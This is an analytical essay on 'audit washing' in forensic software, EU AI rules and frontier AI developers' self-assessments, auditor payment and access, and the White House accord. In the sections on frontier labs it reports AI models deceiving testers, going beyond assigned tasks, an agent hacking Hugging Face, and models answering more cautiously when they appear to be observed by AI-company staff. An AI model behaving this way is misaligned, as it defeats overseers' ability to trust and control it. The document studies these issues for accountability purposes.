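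The standard is meant to establish that the whole process is reliable, including the analyst's choices. In one audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person DNA mixtures, and some of these errors led the software to favor excluding people whose DNA was present. Yet two other laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. They could still comply because the standard has separate requirements to address accuracy and to evaluate the analyst's inputs, and never requires a laboratory to measure how those inputs affect accuracy.

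The laboratories also did not state in advance what would count as acceptable performance. In the Maryland State Police's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, and the laboratory reported that the software had performed as expected. Without a limit set beforehand, it is unclear what result would have been unexpected. The same laboratory used a single four-person sample to test how much results varied between repeated runs. The standard requires "sufficient" studies but does not define that word.

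Most importantly, the tests should establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. At least two federal courts have excluded results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. None of the five audits used the software's errors to set such limits. One described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and another advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in similar cases.

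In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a judge treated a genotyping program's compliance with ASB 018 and another standard as a reason to admit its results. A laboratory meets the definition of audit washing if it cites compliance to show that its results are reliable but its audit never tested the relevant kind of sample.

The study has important limits. Three of the five reports are older than the standard, only Maryland's claims to follow it, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of them. STRmix's makers count 91 US laboratories as users, so five reports are a small sample and may be unrepresentative. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge and a possible bias. The study gives good reason to doubt that compliance with the standard proves the software reliable, though it doesn't show that STRmix is unreliable.

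Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task and the minimum required. For instance, a standard could let each laboratory choose its own acceptable error rate but require it to write the rate down before testing. Laboratories would keep most of the flexibility they want, and software could still fail the test.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on standards and often lets companies apply them to their own products. The Act classes software for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, checking it against requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

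For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Whether an outside body takes part can also depend on whether agreed standards exist, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

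The Act justifies self-assessment mainly on practical grounds. Existing certifiers have experience with product safety, but the risk that hiring software discriminates is very different from the risk that a machine injures someone. The Act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The EU has long let manufacturers declare that many ordinary products meet safety rules, and a provider knows its system better than a newly trained certifier would. Requiring outside approval for every system could also create long queues, without much better checks if the certifiers lacked the skills.

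These arguments are reasonable, and a provider does face outside pressure, because national authorities can demand its documents and impose fines. Customers and applicants can see that the provider has declared its system compliant, but the Act doesn't entitle them to the test results behind the declaration.

When a provider follows the EU's official standards for the Act, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. If the standards only require companies to "consider" or "address" a risk, as ASB 018 does, a company could gain this presumption with very little testing.

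It is too early to judge the quality of these self-assessments. The Act originally scheduled most of the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards running late, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

### Independent audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met their duties under the Act. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Platforms must give auditors access to the relevant data and premises.

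This law fixes two faults in New York's. The auditor has to give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has one month to adopt a report that either explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so and describes what it has done instead. Companies that fail to comply with the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Cen and Alur, a much stronger threat than New York's daily penalty.

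However, the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, and some of the criteria are vague. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform has done so. Platforms may also remove confidential information from the published reports, which can make an auditor's reasoning hard to check.

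Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and there is much less evidence on the quality of these audits than on New York's. An unfavourable opinion is some sign of independence, since it displeases the client, but it doesn't show that the auditor examined the most serious risks. Approved researchers may provide a better test, because another part of the Act gives them access to platforms' internal data. The detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025. If researchers often find serious problems where auditors gave positive opinions, that will be strong evidence that the audits are too weak.

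## How frontier AI developers assess their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mostly assess those models themselves. They test for dangers such as models helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting against instructions. They publish the results in a system card for each new model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several models at once, including some it has not released. The tests in both kinds of document count as self-audits when they have a criterion to meet.

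### From a danger threshold to a release decision

Developers usually reason in three steps. They first name a danger threshold, a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards or no release. One such threshold might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. They then test the model to show that it is below the threshold. If the results seem low enough, they conclude that they can release the model with ordinary safeguards.

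The second step is often the hardest to judge. The threshold concerns what people could do with the model, but the test may be a set of multiple-choice questions about virology. Someone has to decide what score counts as reaching the threshold, and readers need to know that score to follow the argument.

When a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so a careless test that understates those abilities works in the company's favour. By contrast, a company that advertises a model's mathematical ability wants the highest score it can get, so it gives the model good tools and clear instructions. Researchers call this work of getting a model to perform at its best *elicitation*.

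The number of attempts a tester allows can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The ten-attempt figure is more relevant if a criminal could easily try again and recognise a success.

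### Reports that do not explain their conclusions

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in an AI Lab Watch article titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint is that the companies published results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe.

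OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests decided the outcome.

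Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that it was safe.

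He calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", so they do not show how common the problem was, and the reports are now more than a year old. His complaint about missing explanations is better supported, since none of the three reports Reed and colleagues examined stated what would falsify its conclusion.

Without such conditions, a reader cannot tell whether a result could have changed the decision. As far as the public could see, OpenAI might have released o3 on the same terms even if it had answered every question correctly. Anthropic's results seem to have had more effect on its decisions. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the weaker Sonnet 4 did not, so only Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards.

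### A staff survey as evidence of low risk

One of Anthropic's claims is easier to trace than most because METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read some of the private evidence behind it. The claim concerns models that speed up research, including work on building their own successors. If that work became much faster, dangerous abilities might appear before anyone had prepared for them.

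In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked that models could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

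In an invented example, 15 randomly chosen employees all answer "no" to a question. At 95% confidence, up to 18% of the whole staff could still answer "yes". Wrongly counting a sixteenth person, who gave no answer, as another "no" would lower that limit only to 17%. The miscount suggests carelessness, but the small sample weakens the evidence far more.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, other evidence had appeared, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. By METR's account, Anthropic had given a correct assurance on inadequate evidence, which meets the second part of the definition of audit washing. Anthropic seems to have taken the criticism seriously, since METR wrote an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to cover changes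 it expected the company to make.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed how far its models had already sped up its research. The report included a revised threshold for automated AI research, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

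Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the private and public versions. The table shows how the claim appears in each.

| Step | What any reader could see | What METR could also see |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A doubled pace of progress, and a section on how the threshold had changed | |
| Evidence | Scores for some internal models | Training metrics, further benchmark scores and interviews with staff |
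| Estimate | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but with a plausible chance that the true figure exceeded 2 |
| Conclusion | Threshold not met, with less confidence than before | |

Anthropic's risk report covered Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's top model at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. The first measure suggests a large improvement and the second a small one. Outsiders could compare the public scores, but they could not repeat the tests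 or run Model 2 to find out why the results differed.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a developer should reach before the danger becomes serious. Brinsa writes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording therefore understated the speed-up, and although the numerical difference was tiny, it fell right at the threshold.

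METR also made its own estimate for October in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The benchmark data gave a speed-up of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This assessment covers a later period than the August report, so it does not prove that the report was wrong about July.

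Anthropic could not show that the speed-up was below 2, and critics could not show that it was above 2, so the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. It seems more sensible to place that burden on the developer, since waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning. OpenAI took roughly this approach in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

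Anthropic's August claim is at most a mild case of audit washing. The company wrote "not yet" when its private estimate supported only "probably not yet". But it did tell readers that it had become less confident, and it gave METR the private wording that revealed the difference. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not admit in the filing that the August report had been wrong, but it did stop repeating the earlier assurance.

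It is harder to say whether a different estimate would have changed a decision in August. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 anyway, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from the public also does little to reduce this risk, which comes largely from the company using the model in its own research. A threshold would be more useful if the company stated in advance what it will do inside its own laboratories after crossing it.

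Anthropic can also change its thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording for automated research is harder to parse but acceptable. He is more worried about the revised threshold for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He expects any frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Developers sometimes learn that a threshold was badly drawn, so banning changes would be too strict. But a change made when a model is close to the old threshold deserves much more suspicion than one made well in advance.

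The same risk report also contains evidence against a cynical reading. Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers would reject, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed its own mistakes, including a case where AI agents had unmonitored, unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind, partly because Anthropic revealed alarming information it was not obliged to share.

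### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and time with researchers, which is far more than an ordinary reader has. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published.

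METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

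This reason is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI development speeds up too much, a detailed account of how one company sped up could make it worse. But the same information is commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, gave both reasons, according to Brinsa. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own.

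Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators similar access in future, with a rule that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who was still wary and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

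METR published an unfavourable conclusion, so the redactions do not seem to have hidden one, but they did prevent readers from checking METR's judgement. METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who describes the investigation as the work of colleagues, writes that the threshold appears to have been crossed already, which goes further than the "plausible" of METR's review. Readers cannot examine most of the evidence that would decide between the two views.

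METR had also reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change any of the reviewers' conclusions.

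### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It cancelled the model because of its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

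OpenAI probably gave up a good deal by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a new product to sell, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The cancellation was therefore more like a delay than the end of a product line.

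Whatever OpenAI's motives, this self-audit was not ethics theatre, because a test result changed a costly decision. Unlike OpenAI's test of CLIP, it was a test that a model could fail. OpenAI may also have gained a reputation for caution, but it confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, which suggests that it was not seeking publicity.

The public still could not check how strict OpenAI's standard was. Jain's explanation did not give a rate of deception, a limit or a comparison with the models that OpenAI did release, so GPT-6.1 might have slightly exceeded a strict limit or greatly exceeded a loose one. The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to enforce a standard, but it is much weaker evidence that the models that passed are safe.

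A failed test of this kind is also easier to trust than a passed one. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit research group, which gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they could make a model look safer when its developer tests it than when the public uses it. Testers therefore have good reason to worry if a model deceives them despite this tendency.

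Besides the cancellation, safety concerns delayed other work at OpenAI that year, although an incident rather than a self-audit caused some of the earlier delays. After one of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after meeting new safety and security requirements. It then added what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which Astra and similar models had to go through before employees could use them internally. Such a check can stop a model earlier than a release decision can, which matters if the model could do harm inside the company.

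### Criticism from departing staff

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson's view deserves weight because few people could have known better what went into the reports and what stayed out. But a charge of audit washing would require an unsupported statement in a system card, and calling the culture broken doesn't identify one. OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 as a recent case in which it slowed down. Both could be right, since a company might stop a model that clearly fails its tests and still put unreasonable pressure on the staff who run them.

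Others had left before Robinson. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other people who left that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. The Next Web traces the pattern back to 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a safety team and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

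An internal audit depends heavily on people who understand the tests and are willing to object to a launch. When they leave, outsiders lose one of their few sources of information about how the company reaches its conclusions, unless those who left are free to describe what they saw. Departures alone do not show that any particular test was poor, since people leave companies for many reasons. The safety staff could also still influence a release after the summer's departures, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after Heidecke had gone.

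## Outside auditors: payment, access and the duty to respond

An outside auditor has less reason than a developer's own staff to want a model released on time. But hiring one may not fix weak self-audits if the auditor depends too much on the client's fees to risk displeasing it, sees too little of the system, or reports findings that the company ignores.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

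The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an annual environmental audit. A certified auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper include a ban on any firm auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

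Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (the paper calls these second-party auditors "third-party"), worked with the regulator to test whether this arrangement mattered. They had good reason to suspect it did. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, and the plants' owners had asked a court to abolish the audits because nobody followed them up.

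The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
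- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The old reports were especially misleading about particulates, the fine matter in smoke. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did.

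Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution when they were paid from the central pool. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

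The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants could still choose, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. The experiment therefore gives little support to a reform that copies only one part. The old system already had mandatory rotation and the threat of decertification, and more than a quarter of its audits were still false.

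### How far the experiment applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. The pressure on auditors is probably similar in AI, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. A central pool seems fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a body outside the industry could pick the auditor.

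Re-checking an AI audit would be harder than re-checking a pollution audit, where a second team can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and the law sets a pollution limit. Competent AI auditors may disagree in good faith, as the wide range of METR's estimates of Anthropic's research speed-up suggests. If auditors earned more for matching a second team's result, they might also prefer tests that are easy to repeat over tests that reveal more.

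An auditor who does more audits is also more likely to face a re-check. If each plant has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants faces an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them will be re-checked. An auditor whose only client is a frontier developer would face a 20% chance. With so few developers, it would make sense to re-check every audit. Random assignment would also require several auditors who can do the work and have no ties to the developer.

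Finally, the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish them. A US developer that receives a bad audit report currently has much less to fear, so honest reports might change its behaviour less.

### Who pays for AI evaluations now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. A small group of outside evaluators did work for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the known funding came from a few philanthropies, companies and governments. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other financial ties.

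Funding can compromise a test even if nobody asks for a lenient result. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, where OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. They point out that a developer can invalidate such a benchmark without training on the questions, for instance by choosing the model version that scores best on them.

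An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still face doubts about its independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. A funder who expects catastrophe might prefer alarming results, just as a developer prefers reassuring ones. Readers should be able to find out about such ties, even though a tie doesn't show that an evaluator slanted any particular result.

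### What an auditor learns from different kinds of access

Even a well-paid and impartial auditor can report only what the developer allows it to see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Run test questions and try by hand to defeat safeguards |
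| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use those probabilities to guide attacks |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to train it further | Run stronger automated attacks, study mechanisms and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Trace faults to the data or to decisions, and design better tests |

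A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs will make the model fail, and there are far too many inputs to try them all. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output. A program can then adjust the input step by step to find one that makes the model fail, which is usually much faster than guessing.

Further training can reveal abilities that questioning the model does not. Suppose a model refuses to discuss how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A black-box auditor can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. An auditor who can train the model further may be able to remove the refusals and find out. The difference matters a great deal if someone might steal the weights or if customers can train the model.

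Black-box results can also mislead. A product may combine a model with a filter that blocks bad outputs. An auditor who sees only the final answers can't test the two separately, and so may miss that the model is dangerous whenever the filter fails. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors with white-box access still need outside-the-box access, because they can't learn from the weights what the model was trained on or whether the developer's own staff had already found a problem. An auditor can also have plenty of inside information without using the model, as METR did when it assessed Anthropic's unreleased models.

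Developers reasonably worry that wider access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure on the model through a controlled connection, without letting them copy the weights. They say this would allow every other white-box technique they list. Developers could also have auditors work in secure rooms, under legal agreements like those in other industries.

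The paper makes a strong case that deeper access allows better tests, but it can't show how often auditors would use that access well. Some of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and could benefit from deeper access. Its most practical recommendation is for auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, which takes very little effort. Readers need this information because a finding of no dangerous abilities means much less if the auditor could only ask the model questions.

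### Legal protection for outside auditors

Developers can refuse access to auditors they dislike. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in areas such as finance, health care and environmental protection. All of them gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, such as a right to enter a building and inspect its records. Outsiders who examine AI products seldom have such a right.

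Raji and colleagues write that a well-designed audit system can give auditors privileges such as access and legal immunity, partly to protect them from retaliation. Immunity matters most to uninvited auditors. A researcher who creates hundreds of test accounts to look for discrimination may break a website's terms of use, and the company could close the accounts or threaten to sue. Insiders face other risks. According to the paper, Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

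The researchers also want rules on who is qualified to audit and what must happen after an audit. Accreditation would make it safer to grant auditors immunity, because a thief could not avoid prosecution by claiming to be an auditor. But whoever controls accreditation could exclude critics. ProPublica's journalists had no accreditation when they analysed Northpointe's reoffending score, and a law that protected only accredited auditors would do little for similar investigations.

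*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives another reason to protect a wide range of outsiders. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company employs, and they are more varied than most developers' staff. The report adds that they need developers' permission to test and a way to tell other affected companies what they find, because a fault in one model may affect many products that other companies have built on it.

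Developers see outside assessment as more optional. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how such assessments can confirm a safety claim, add independence and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when to use them.

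### Whether developers respond

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined what developers do after an outsider reports a problem. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
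|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might count as a safety hazard, so developers can't easily dismiss the result by objecting that critics invented the standard.

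A finding counted as having a response only if the developer took a specific measure, documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. Such measures included changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. Only 25 of the 179 findings met this test. The other 154 would include any fault that a developer fixed without saying so, or fixed and announced without crediting the evaluator.

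Developers almost certainly responded to some findings without documenting it. A developer may already have known about a fault, may have replaced the model before the report appeared, or may keep quiet about a new safeguard so that attackers don't learn how it works. It may also have looked into a finding and reasonably concluded that it was wrong. The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence, and the share of findings that developers ignored is probably lower. However, the share with no adequate response would fall below half only if developers had dealt properly with at least 65 of the 154 without documenting it.

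The researchers found that policymakers had taken up just 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

Manheim and colleagues argue that when developers quietly fix faults, the public gets a false picture of how often models fail, and other developers do not learn about fixes that work. They want auditors to report serious faults even when the company corrects them before release, as a financial auditor would report a material misstatement that a client had since corrected.

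The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs. Europe's rules for large online platforms already set a similar requirement, giving platforms one month to answer an auditor's recommendations. A developer with a duty to reply could still reject a finding and give its reasons, which outsiders could then judge.

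### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should run internal controls that monitor its models, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

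This structure is sensible, particularly because the auditor's findings would reach directors who do not run the product teams, which would make it harder for a manager to hide a bad result. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories set no dates in September. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines below, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from the White House's statement. (The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Elon Musk had signed the accord for xAI.)

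| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines require the companies to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. The companies will write those standards themselves. Google and Facebook also chose the criteria for their privacy assessments, with poor results. The short hiring deadline probably favours auditors that the companies already know. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

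It is unclear how much the auditors will examine. In September the companies agreed to have an outsider check whether their controls work. In December the White House described the job more broadly, saying the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). A company could have excellent controls for the risks it thought of and still release a dangerous model. It would be audit washing for a company to advertise that an independent auditor had found its models safe if the auditor had checked only its controls.

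### Critics and defenders of the accord

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but calls it a critical gap that the text doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's example of a conflict is a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later audits them.

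Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the minimum qualifications and accreditation that the article recommends. But anyone can check the main criticism against the four questions that Goodman and Trehu ask about audits. The accord partly answers "what", since the auditor should examine the controls. It requires an external and independent auditor, but otherwise has almost nothing on "who" or "how".

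Other critics think better audits would not be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him and several of the accord's defenders.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it would not be the last measure, which is probably the best defence of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Congress has been unable to agree on a law, while a voluntary scheme can begin within months. It could also give lawmakers some experience of which audit methods work before they make any compulsory.

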